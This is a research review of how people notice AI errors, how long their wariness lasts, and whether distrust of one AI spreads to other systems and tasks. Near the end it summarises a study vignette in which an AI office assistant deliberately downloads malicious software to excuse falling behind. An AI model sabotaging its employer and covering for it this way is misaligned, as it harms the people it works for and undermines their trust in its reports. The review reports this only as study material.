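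Anthis and colleagues preregistered a prediction that errors on simple diagrams would put people off more than errors on complex ones, because they are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. There were hints of an effect in participants' ratings of how useful AI is and among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

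The null result is evidence against the hope that users learn more from a ridiculous mistake than from an ordinary one. An AI that fails at something easy gives people a reason to doubt their ability to predict where it will fail. But the participants may have been sensible to ignore the difference, because both patterns of error were easy to learn in this experiment, and anyone who cared only about the tool's overall success rate had no reason to bid less when it failed on simple diagrams.

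A person's bid also doesn't show whether their opinion of the tool changed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined such changes directly in *The Belief Update Gate* by reanalysing an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks involving grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On every task, they saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimate moved by less than five points after 76.4% of the tasks, including the 67.3% after which it did not move.

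The researchers compared these estimates with a benchmark for how far a person should move:

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

where p₀ is the person's opening estimate, S is the number of observations that this estimate is worth to them, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers they have seen since. Laplace's rule from the previous section is the special case in which p₀ is 50% and S is 2.

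On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark (a slope of 0.49). Among the estimates that moved at all, however, the slope was 0.95, close to a full response. The low average therefore combines many estimates that didn't move with a smaller number that moved by roughly the right amount. The 0.95 slope covers only the cases in which people visibly responded, so it doesn't show that people are generally good learners.

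Biswas and colleagues use this result to distinguish three failures that an average can hide. After an error, a person may not change their opinion of the AI, may change it too little, or may change it but rely on the AI as much as before. If finding an invented reference doesn't lower the student's opinion of her chatbot, a running count of its mistakes might help her. If she thinks badly of it but still pastes in its references, she needs something that prompts her to act on that opinion. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were closer to this second situation. They rated the assistant that had never been right 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still switched to its answer.

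Leaving an estimate unchanged after a new result can be reasonable. Suppose the student thinks her model is right 80% of the time and gives that estimate the weight of ten observations. One more right answer should raise it to 9/11, or about 82%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 8/11, or about 73%. If she thinks in round numbers, she can reasonably stay at 80% after the right answer, but she should lower her estimate after the wrong one. Participants did change their estimates more often when a result was further from what they had expected.

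That explanation doesn't apply to everyone. Some participants never changed their estimates during the 30 tasks. At the start of a set of tasks, their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points, about the same as other people's. Their average error was the same at the end, while the others' had fallen to about 21 points. Boredom with the slider may partly explain why they didn't change their estimates, but if they learned anything, they didn't report it.

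Users may notice some glaring errors without being told about them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, looked for the effects of such errors in an experiment where 377 people judged from photographs whether somebody was over 21. For each of 160 photographs, participants gave a probability, saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their answer. They never learned the person's real age. The researchers treated the AI's verdict as an "obvious mistake" from a participant's perspective if it contradicted a belief held with at least 90% confidence and the participant barely changed their answer after seeing it. They counted only participants who had revised an answer at least once before.

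After one of these apparent mistakes, participants revised their answer to the next photograph 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. Part of this gap probably arises because people who seldom listen to the AI produce more of these events and also revise less on the next photograph. When Kovach and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the round, participants' current beliefs and the AI's advice, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer statistically significant. A small drop, also of 0.7 points, remained in how far people moved towards the AI's verdict, so an unconfirmed error had at most a small effect on the next judgment.

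Many of these "obvious mistakes" may not have been mistakes. The AI was right about 76% of the photographs, while participants' first answers were right only 62% of the time. People often took a contradiction as a reason to doubt themselves. When the AI contradicted participants who were at least 90% sure, they moved an average of 20 to 29 points towards its answer, compared with about 8 points when they had been nearly undecided. Sperber and colleagues pointed out that when someone contradicts what we believe, we can lose confidence in the speaker or in the belief. Participants had some reason to give up the belief, given how accurate this AI was, but someone who habitually does so will also defer to the AI when it is wrong.

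### Does fluent AI slip past vigilance?

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) offers an explanation for why users miss AI errors. Maynard interprets Sperber and colleagues' account of vigilance as saying that people look for reasons to doubt what they hear and provisionally accept it if they find none. A speaker's hesitation is one such reason. Fluent speech about a difficult subject is reassuring because it usually takes knowledge to produce, as is patient help because it takes effort. A language model can easily produce fluent, helpful text whether or not the content is right.

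Maynard calls AI's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals". They are real, so there is no deception to detect, but they don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill that they would in a person.

Maynard argues that people's ability to cope with other easily produced signals, such as advertising, may not carry over to chatbots. In this account, people discount an advertisement because they know that anybody can call a product the best, and because they can see what the seller stands to gain. A chatbot's answer seems to have taken effort, addresses the user's own question and comes from a system with no visible stake in being believed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly attributes unnoticed errors to plausible wording, readers' mental shortcuts and the effort of verification.

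Maynard's argument is theoretical, but some results from Jones and colleagues bear on it. In their third experiment, half of the participants saw only a one-line message naming an answer, instead of having a conversation with the assistant. On the last question, where the assistant was always wrong, 17% of these participants switched to its answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Fluent explanation evidently made a false answer more persuasive. However, the model was meant to persuade people, while Maynard is concerned with systems meant to help them.

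Jones and colleagues found that participants who were more inclined to effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which is evidence against Maynard's speculation that cognitively sophisticated users may be more vulnerable. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable in physics, logic or probability were not detectably harder to persuade.

The main evidence that vigilance still works on fluent AI text comes from *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave each of 99 Polish students one of three dialogues in which an AI assistant advised someone about exercise and mental health. One dialogue was accurate. Another made unsupported claims, such as that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third described made-up biology, in which electromagnetic fields from contracting muscles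 realign neural pathways. GPT-4 wrote all three in the same format and length, so the two false dialogues should have been about as fluent as the accurate one.

Students rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue at 5.3 out of 7, the moderately pseudoscientific one at 3.7 and the extreme one at 3.4. Those with more intellectual humility, meaning they were readier to accept that their own views about health might be wrong, rated the pseudoscience lower but not the accurate advice. Rządeczka and colleagues interpret this as discernment rather than general suspicion, and argue that people can still detect attempts at exploitation in AI-written content. They call the evidence for this selectivity suggestive rather than conclusive, because each group had only 33 students and read only one dialogue.

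The result shows that fluency alone is not enough to make people believe whatever they read, but it is only partly reassuring. The students did not reliably distinguish the moderate pseudoscience from the extreme version. A rating of 3.7 is close to the middle of the scale, which suggests uncertainty more than disbelief. Students' willingness to share the dialogue also did not differ reliably between the three versions. The questionnaire, like other tests of this kind, prompted them to be critical.

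Maynard and Rządeczka and colleagues can both be largely right, because they address different targets of vigilance. Maynard's argument is mainly about vigilance towards the source and how it communicates. The students reacted to content that sounded wrong, and they found the dialogue equally credible whether or not they thought an AI had taken part. Vigilance towards content may protect students from claims about brain detoxification, but an invented reference contains no strange claim, so Maynard's worry seems justified in that case.

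Maynard accepts that much human vigilance is learned, as when people learned to distrust advertising over the twentieth century. Users may therefore get better at judging fluent AI text if they notice its errors often enough to learn from them.

### Do errors become harder to see as models improve?

Experts miss many AI errors even when their task is to review the AI's output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.1 by the formula for d′ given earlier, which is clearly better than guessing but far below the 2.4 of the discerning user in the earlier example. Noticing a problem also did little to change the experts' own ratings. They revised 21% of them after a wrong assessment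 from the AI and 17% after a correct one.

Few studies seem to have directly compared how often people catch errors by stronger and weaker models. Several have made the comparison using AI models as the checkers instead. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that checked them. The checkers caught errors by weaker models more easily, partly because weaker models more often made surface-level errors such as contradicting themselves.

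*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in advanced mathematics. Checkers identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4 more easily than errors by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sonnet 4 was poor at finding errors in the stronger models' work, and a user who asks a capable model about an unfamiliar subject has much the same difficulty.

AI explanations don't necessarily help either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models by how well AI raters could use each model's reasoning to judge whether its answer was right. The raters were worse at recognizing wrong answers from the stronger models. If people respond like these raters, better models will make fewer errors, but their explanations will make those errors harder to notice. People may respond to different cues, however, and developers have since replaced all the models in these comparisons.

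Jones and colleagues provide a little evidence from human participants, because they used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. On the questions common to both models, GPT-4.5 admitted that the participant was right in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was told to defend a wrong answer, while GPT-5 never did. Only 8% of participants who disagreed with a model switched to its assigned answer after it conceded, compared with 71% when it did not. GPT-5 was probably just better at following instructions, but without its concessions participants lost one of the plainest signs that an answer was wrong.

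Some AI errors are omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and AI models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that both had the most trouble with omissions. The AI models caught 30% to 68% of omissions, depending on the model, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. Unlike a contradiction, which is visible in the text, an omission is noticeable only to a reader who knows what should be there.

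Noticing AI errors matters more as people hand whole tasks to AI and read only a report at the end. Someone who did not follow the work may not know which steps the report should mention.

AI errors do not necessarily become harder to notice as models become more capable. *Justified or Just Convincing?* argues that models' reasoning could be made much easier to judge without making their answers less accurate, because accuracy and ease of judging did not go together in its comparison. If developers managed this, users might notice more of the remaining errors and learn from them.

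Without such help, the student may learn from far fewer errors with a better model. If her old model invents 20 references in 100 and she notices half of them, she catches one for every 10 references she reads. If the new model invents 2 in 100 and she notices only a quarter because they look more convincing, she catches one in every 200. Looking up each reference would expose even convincing inventions. But the new model may also cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't make, and the student will find that error only if she reads the paper.

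## How long does wariness of one AI system last?

Suppose the student does catch her chatbot inventing a reference, and then gets good answers from it for the rest of the term. Whether she is still careful by the end of term depends on how quickly good experience outweighs bad. Engineering psychologists have studied the same question in people who operate automated equipment. Some of their experiments record both what operators check and how much they say they trust the machine, and the two do not always match.

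### A simulated life-support system

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has run several experiments using a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits automatically. Now and then something breaks, such as a valve or a sensor, and a red warning light comes on. The operator has to identify the cause and order the right repair. If the order is correct, the light turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to control the system by hand until she orders the right repair.

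An automated aid proposes a diagnosis for each fault. The operator can accept it at once, or check it first by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which shows its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so checking competes with other work.

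In earlier experiments with the simulation, between 21% and 75% of participants made a commission error, meaning they followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether a single failure by an automated aid makes operators more careful later on, in the second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. The 88 participants were engineering students who had first learned to diagnose faults without the aid. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, and it then gave one group 5 correct diagnoses and the other 20. The remaining two groups received the same 5 or 20 correct diagnoses without the initial error. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong for all four groups.

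Each half-hour had about five faults, so the longer sessions lasted two hours. All participants expected two and a half hours, which kept them from guessing when the session would end.

The students also all knew that the aid could fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey write in *Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference report on the same 88 students, that the experimenters described the aid as highly but not perfectly reliable and warned everyone to check each diagnosis. So all the groups had been warned, but they differed in whether they had seen the aid fail early on.

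### Trust recovered while checking stayed high

Manzey and colleagues tracked trust and checking in the two groups that worked for two hours. Both groups began with fairly high trust on a ten-point scale. In one group, an early wrong diagnosis cut trust sharply. Trust was still reduced after five correct diagnoses and took about 20 to recover. In the other group, which saw no failure until the end, trust kept rising for the first hour and a half. The wrong diagnosis at the end then lowered it to slightly below its starting level.

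Operators who had seen the early failure, however, kept checking more than the others through all four half-hours, with no reliable sign that the difference was shrinking. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% among the others, so they skipped about a third as many. The extra checking did not measurably slow them down. Across all four groups, 4.5% of operators who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 20.4% of those who had not.

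Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. If so, researchers who rely on a questionnaire could conclude that people were no longer wary while they were still acting warily.

However, the contrast between trust and checking is less clear than it sounds, because the two were compared with different baselines. Trust recovered relative to the operators' own ratings before the session. Manzey and colleagues had no such baseline for checking, since the failure came with the first fault, so they could only compare it with checking in the group that had seen no failure. Compared with that group, the operators' trust never fully recovered either.

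Checking could still plausibly outlast distrust. An operator who gets a wrong diagnosis in the first few minutes has a reason to start clicking through the readings, and once this becomes routine, she no longer needs to be suspicious to keep doing it. The student might likewise keep looking up references out of habit after she has stopped worrying about them.

### Did the protection fade?

The overall figures of 4.5% and 20.4% combine the short sessions with the long ones. The table shows how many people in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

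| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Difference | 27.3 points | 4.5 points |

Most of the protection seemed to disappear within two hours, but the rise in mistakes among operators who had seen a failure came from two people, and each person in these groups accounts for 4.5 percentage points. If two of those 44 operators were going to make the mistake regardless of how long they had worked, chance alone would put both in the same group about half the time.

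The gap narrowed mostly because fewer of the operators who had seen no failure followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5. We would expect the opposite if success breeds carelessness. Two hours of practice may have made these operators better at reading the gauges, or this difference too may be due to chance.

The same numbers are too small to show that the protection lasts. Two people out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 29%. An experiment would need roughly 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but with only 11 errors among 88 people, they would probably have missed all but a large effect.

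The checking records are better evidence of persistence because they cover 20 faults for each operator in the longer sessions, rather than a single yes-or-no result. They show a steady difference for two hours, but it is uncertain how much that difference improved safety by the end.

### Looking without seeing

Checking only helps if people take in what they look at. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The other 6 had skipped some of those readings.

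The simulation stopped as soon as each participant had decided, and the researchers then asked what the readings had shown. Four of those five could not report them correctly. Three of the four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 people who caught the error, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

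Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In their first experiment, too, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the error spent much longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while people who missed it went through those readings as quickly as the rest.

The questions in the second experiment tested memory, which is an imperfect guide to attention. Somebody might see a low nitrogen flow, accept the diagnosis anyway and then remember the value that the diagnosis implied. People who noticed the contradiction also had more reason to remember it. The timing evidence from the first experiment doesn't have this weakness, and together the two experiments make a fairly good case.

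The 97.4% figure is therefore a count of clicks, some of which may not have involved any real checking. The student could likewise search the library catalogue for an invented title, see a similar title at the top of the results and move on.

### Warnings, practice and experience

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an influential review that Manzey himself wrote with Raja Parasuraman. It covers complacency, which is monitoring a usually reliable automated system too little, and automation bias, which is giving an automated aid's advice too much weight or too little scrutiny. The review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as novices.

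The life-support results support the claim about instructions. Every participant was warned to check each diagnosis, yet a fifth of those who had not yet seen the aid fail accepted a wrong diagnosis from it. The claim about training is harder to reconcile with the effect of the early failure, which reduced commission errors a good deal but did not eliminate them, unless "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice with an aid that works also differs from practice with one that fails, because a working aid mostly gives people reasons to relax. Manzey and colleagues suggest that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

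An earlier experiment by the same group compared experiencing a diagnostic aid's failures with only being warned about them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported on 23 students who used a version of the same simulation. During training, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults in one group, while the other group only heard that such failures were possible. In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. In the group that had only heard a warning, 80% failed to notice this fault in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms.

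When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The gap closed because the warned group improved, while the trained group stayed as careful as before. The warned group seems to have learned from one real failure what the trained group had learned in training. So the training helped mostly because people learned the lesson before a failure that counted. It did not help against wrong diagnoses, which 74% of all participants followed. The percentages are rough because each group had only around ten people, but the first gap was wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

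### After a run of confident errors

An unbroken run of correct diagnoses restored people's trust in the life-support aid. Most chatbots keep making some mistakes, so trust in them may recover differently.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer to a question with a confidence score, such as 91%. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know the answers and the confidence score was their main clue. The AI was right about 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right.

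One group answered ten ordinary questions, and then the AI gave five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence score of at least 70%. The AI went back to normal for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw the confident errors, and its bets stayed lower to the end.

That caution cost participants money. A correct judgment won as much as an incorrect one lost, so anyone who was right more than half the time and indifferent to risk should have bet the full 10 cents. Those who had seen the five errors judged 78% of answers correctly, so betting the full amount would have earned them an average of 5.6 cents per question. They earned about 4.0 cents per question after the errors, while the comparison group earned 5.2.

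Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors the AI made from one to nine. People who saw nine judged 72% of the AI's answers correctly in the first stretch afterwards and 84% in the last third of the game, compared with 92% for people who saw none. Their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. They had apparently regained much of their ability to tell when to believe the AI but were still reluctant to bet on it.

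The bets are an odd measure of trust, because a player who felt sure that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that. A low bet therefore shows doubt about one's own judgment, not necessarily a low opinion of the AI. The five confident errors had shown players that the confidence score could be misleading, and they couldn't know whether it would be again. About 13 of the 45 later answers were also wrong, though with lower confidence. Without an unbroken run of good answers, players had less reason to forgive the AI than the life-support operators did.

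Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the damage as long-term, but the average session took 6.7 minutes, so the 45 questions took about five minutes. They acknowledge that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust.

Trust can also return when a system has not improved. Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson (2024), in *Do Mistakes Matter?*, had ten younger adults lie in a hospital bed while a robot wiped shaving cream off their legs. Their trust fell when the researchers had the robot start making mistakes, then returned to its starting level although the mistakes continued. The same people's trust in a robot that fed them fell and stayed low. Ten people is a small sample, but the first result raises the possibility that users get used to errors that turn out to do little harm.

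### Early errors and late errors

If one bad experience can have a lasting effect, its timing may matter. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine that they were looking for military threats or moderating social media with the help of an AI. Each person saw the AI classify 14 images. Depending on the group, it either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image. The mistake was serious or minor, and came first, last or at a random point.

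Afterwards, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The average was 3.01 when the mistake came last and 3.11 when it came first. Trust was lowest after serious mistakes at the end, averaging 2.72, compared with 3.35 after minor ones at the end. When Freel and colleagues compared individual groups and corrected for the number of comparisons, the only reliable differences involved serious late mistakes in the military role.

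The design cannot separate an error's timing from the evidence that follows it. Everyone rated the AI after the last image, when people who saw a late mistake had only just seen it and people who saw an early one had since watched 13 correct classifications. The early group's slightly higher ratings may therefore be another case of trust recovering. One participant who saw the mistake first wrote that the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

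Other evidence on timing is thin and inconsistent. An experiment summarised by the Berlin University Alliance also found higher trust ratings after an early error than after a late one, but no difference in how far people followed the AI's advice. Its researchers wonder whether most participants noticed the errors. *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project summary from Indiana University, reports the opposite, that early mistakes reduce trust more than late ones, even when the AI is accurate afterwards.

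Both patterns could be real. After an early error, trust has more time to recover if people keep watching the system's answers. If the error makes them pay less attention to the system, they see less of its later accuracy, and their first impression stays.

### When people stop looking

The life-support operators could not opt out of receiving the aid's diagnoses. It gave one for every fault, and each time they checked a diagnosis, they learned whether it was right. A disappointed chatbot user can stop using the chatbot and never learn how good its later answers would have been.

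Researchers who study learning call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one or a cold one. Avoiding every lid protects the cat from burns, but it also keeps the cat from learning that most lids are cold.

The effect makes people too pessimistic on average, even if each of them reacts sensibly to what they have seen. Suppose a model invents 20% of its references, and 100 students each ask it for five, check them all, and give up on the model if two or more are invented. About 26 students will give up. Each of them has seen a rate of invented references at least double the true one, and none of them will collect the evidence that would correct this. About 33 others will have seen no invented references and will think too well of the model, but they will keep using it and will find out if they keep checking.

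Researchers in the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University describe an experiment in which people seem to have missed an automated system's improvement. The system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, but participants' trust in it fell throughout, even after it had stopped making mistakes.

The Dalhousie researchers suggest that participants learned early that their own judgment was better, stopped considering the system's recommendations, and so never noticed them improve. Nobody told participants how well the system was doing, so they could only have found out by assessing the recommendations themselves.

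Another mechanism could have contributed. Without the right answers, people have to judge a system by whether it agrees with them. On questions with two possible answers, someone who is right 75% of the time will disagree with a perfect system on a quarter of the trials. If she trusts her own answers more than the system's, each disagreement will look like a system error, so she could become more distrustful even if she paid close attention for all 300 trials.

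The children in Ronfard and Lane's sticker game had neither problem, because they learned whether the woman's advice was correct even when they had rejected it. That may be partly why their trust came back so readily.

Overtrust can sustain itself in a similar way. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which correct advice raises trust, trust reduces checking, and people check even less when nothing bad happens as a result. In the simulation, the loop breaks when the operator accepts a wrong diagnosis, because the warning light stays red. A student writing a thesis gets no such signal, so one who stops looking up references can go on believing that they are all real.

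A user who keeps using a model and checking its answers will find out whether it is better or worse than she thought. She will learn nothing more about it if she stops using it, and little if she accepts everything it produces.

### From hours to years

Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that the effects they studied usually develop over months and years at work, while a laboratory has to produce them within hours. They say it is hard to judge how this affected the strength of their results. They followed participants' wariness for at most about two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. A student who gets 40 good answers a week from her chatbot would get 20 in half a week and about 2,000 in a year.

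Forgetting is probably not the main danger over such periods, since small children remembered for a week which of two strangers had been accurate. More seriously, the laboratory gave people unusually strong reasons to keep checking. They were told to check, they knew that researchers were recording their work, and each check took only a few clicks. The student would spend forty minutes a week checking forty references at a minute each, and in many weeks she would find no errors. Steady checking for two hours in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that she would keep this up for a year.

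However, she would not have to rely on a single lesson for that long. In the life-support experiment, a second failure lowered trust again, though by less than the first. If her chatbot invents 2 references in 100 and she looks up every one, she will find an invented one a little less than once a week on average. Those reminders could keep her wary for years, even if the effect of each wore off within a few weeks. But she gets them only while she is still checking. Once she stops, she can't tell invented references from real ones, and nothing in her daily use of the chatbot would prompt her to start checking again.

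## Does wariness of one AI spread to other AIs and other tasks?

The operators in the life-support simulation used the same aid for the same job throughout, but a student who catches her chatbot inventing references could start doubting the references other chatbots give her, her own chatbot's summaries and translations, or both. Research on what people do seems to conflict. People who hear that one algorithm has failed tend to expect another to fail too, but people who have experienced one kind of failure may be no better prepared for a different kind from the same machine.

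### From one system to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people on how much people hold one failure against others of the same kind. In one study, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job for Kentucky was to get it wrong. The average rating was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person.

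Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference. They also found it in a nationally representative American sample and among people who worked or had trained in computing. The effect is consistent but modest. In the main studies, d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, ranged from 0.32 to 0.65. A d of 0.35 means that roughly 60% of the time, somebody who had read about an algorithm would give a higher rating than somebody who had read about a person. At 0.65 the figure is 68%, and 50% would mean no difference.

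They attribute the effect to people's belief that AI systems are much alike. Participants rated algorithms that do this kind of work as more similar to one another (5.6 out of 7) than people who do it (4.5), and this could statistically account for about 70% of the effect. But participants answered the similarity questions after judging the second system, so some may have chosen answers to fit that judgment.

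More convincing evidence comes from an experiment that changed how similar the systems seemed. Some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. They rated the second algorithm 4.6 on average, compared with 5.3 among people who had not read this, and their rating was no longer reliably different from the rating for a person. In another study, the difference also disappeared when a human official was to make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. But participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who did badly.

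Longoni and colleagues describe the effect as overgeneralisation, because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. Generalising may be more reasonable with chatbots, because products from different companies can run on the same underlying model, and developers train their models in similar ways on similar text. If one chatbot invents references, the student has good reason to suspect the others.

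An important gap in these studies is that every participant read about a failure. The studies can show that people expect worse of a second algorithm than of a second person, but not how much reading about the failure changed either expectation. Some participants may already have thought that algorithms were bad at calculating benefits. That can't fully explain the difference, because a few sentences about contractors would hardly have removed a general dislike of algorithms.

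In another study, people rated the chance of a similar failure after a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits. They rated it at 5.1 for another algorithm but only 4.2 for another brand. A chatbot is both an algorithm and a branded product. If the student thinks of hers mainly as one company's product, she may judge a competitor's chatbot afresh, but if she thinks of it as "an AI", she will probably be more suspicious of the competitor's too.

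*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested whether misconduct by one AI affects people's opinion of other AIs. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant followed normal procedure. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that type were to behave immorally in various ways, on a scale from 1 to 7. Reading about the misconduct raised the average rating from 2.7 to 3.9 for chatbot assistants and from 2.7 to 3.5 for human ones, and the two increases did not differ reliably.

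The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked participants to rate AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating for AIs from 2.5 to 3.6 when Ezal was an AI, but hardly changed the rating for humans when Ezal was human. The increase for AIs in general was about 40% as large as the increase for Ezal itself, so participants distinguished between Ezal and other AIs but still blamed the others a good deal.

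Manoli and colleagues, like Longoni and colleagues, suggest that people see AIs as a uniform group and humans as a varied one. Personal assistants may seem uniform too, which would explain why a human assistant's misconduct counted against other assistants in the first experiment. But the second experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change kept the misconduct from counting against humans in general.

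It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary errors. Sperber and colleagues distinguished doubts about a speaker's competence from doubts about their benevolence, and an assistant that sabotages its employer raises mostly the second kind. The student's chatbot was merely wrong, so she could reasonably conclude that chatbots are unreliable with references without thinking any of them malicious.

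### From one function to another

The experiment by Bahner and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that people become wary only of the kind of error they have experienced. In it, 23 students used an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Students who had experienced missed alarms in training were far less likely to overlook the next missed alarm than students who had only heard a warning. But when the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, both groups followed it about equally often.

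The records of which readings the students opened also suggest that missed alarms taught them to watch for faults the aid might miss, but not to doubt its diagnoses. In the two minutes before each fault, when everything seemed normal, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. Once the aid announced a diagnosis, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify it.

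Bahner and colleagues report that a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Participants whose aid gave wrong diagnoses during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system any more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, people seem to have become more careful only about the kind of failure they had experienced.

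With only 11 or 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of spread. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if seeing missed alarms cut the share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis from about 75% to 20% or less. Bahner and colleagues also acknowledge a contrary result from 1996, when Muir and Moray found that distrust did spread between a system's functions.

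The students who had experienced missed alarms were partly justified in distrusting only the aid's alarms. Before the wrong diagnosis came, they had watched the aid diagnose 19 faults correctly and none incorrectly, which was good evidence that its diagnoses were sound. But the experimenters had told everyone to cross-check the system, and the students who skipped those checks did worse when the diagnosis was wrong.

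How carefully students checked one function also did little to predict how carefully they checked the other. Over the first nine faults, students who would later catch the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, while those who would follow it opened 49%. The two groups did not differ in how closely they watched for missed alarms. Similarly, a student who looks up every reference may not think to ask what her chatbot left out of a summary, and her habit won't help her find the omission because it gives her nothing to look up.

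### From one task to the next

Users have a harder time telling a chatbot's strengths from its weaknesses than they do with an alarm and a diagnosis, which are separate functions with separate track records, because a chatbot does dozens of jobs through one text box.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people manage this. *The Belief Update Gate* reanalyses their experiment, in which people learned after every question whether the AI was right. Participants did the grammar, travel and image tasks in separate sets of ten, in random order, with the same simulated AI throughout. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for images, and asked participants to estimate it before each set.

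Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's final estimate on one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate on the next was typically 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. Suppose one person finishes the grammar questions thinking the AI is right 40% of the time, and another finishes the images thinking it is right 80% of the time. If both then start on the travel plans, their first estimates would typically be 12 to 17 points apart, although neither has seen the AI plan a trip.

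Some of this could reflect differences between people, since an optimist may give high estimates for everything. But the random order helps rule that out as a full explanation. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next opening estimate. This link disappeared once the analysis controlled for what the person had come to believe, so what people saw seems to have changed their beliefs, which then carried over to the next task.

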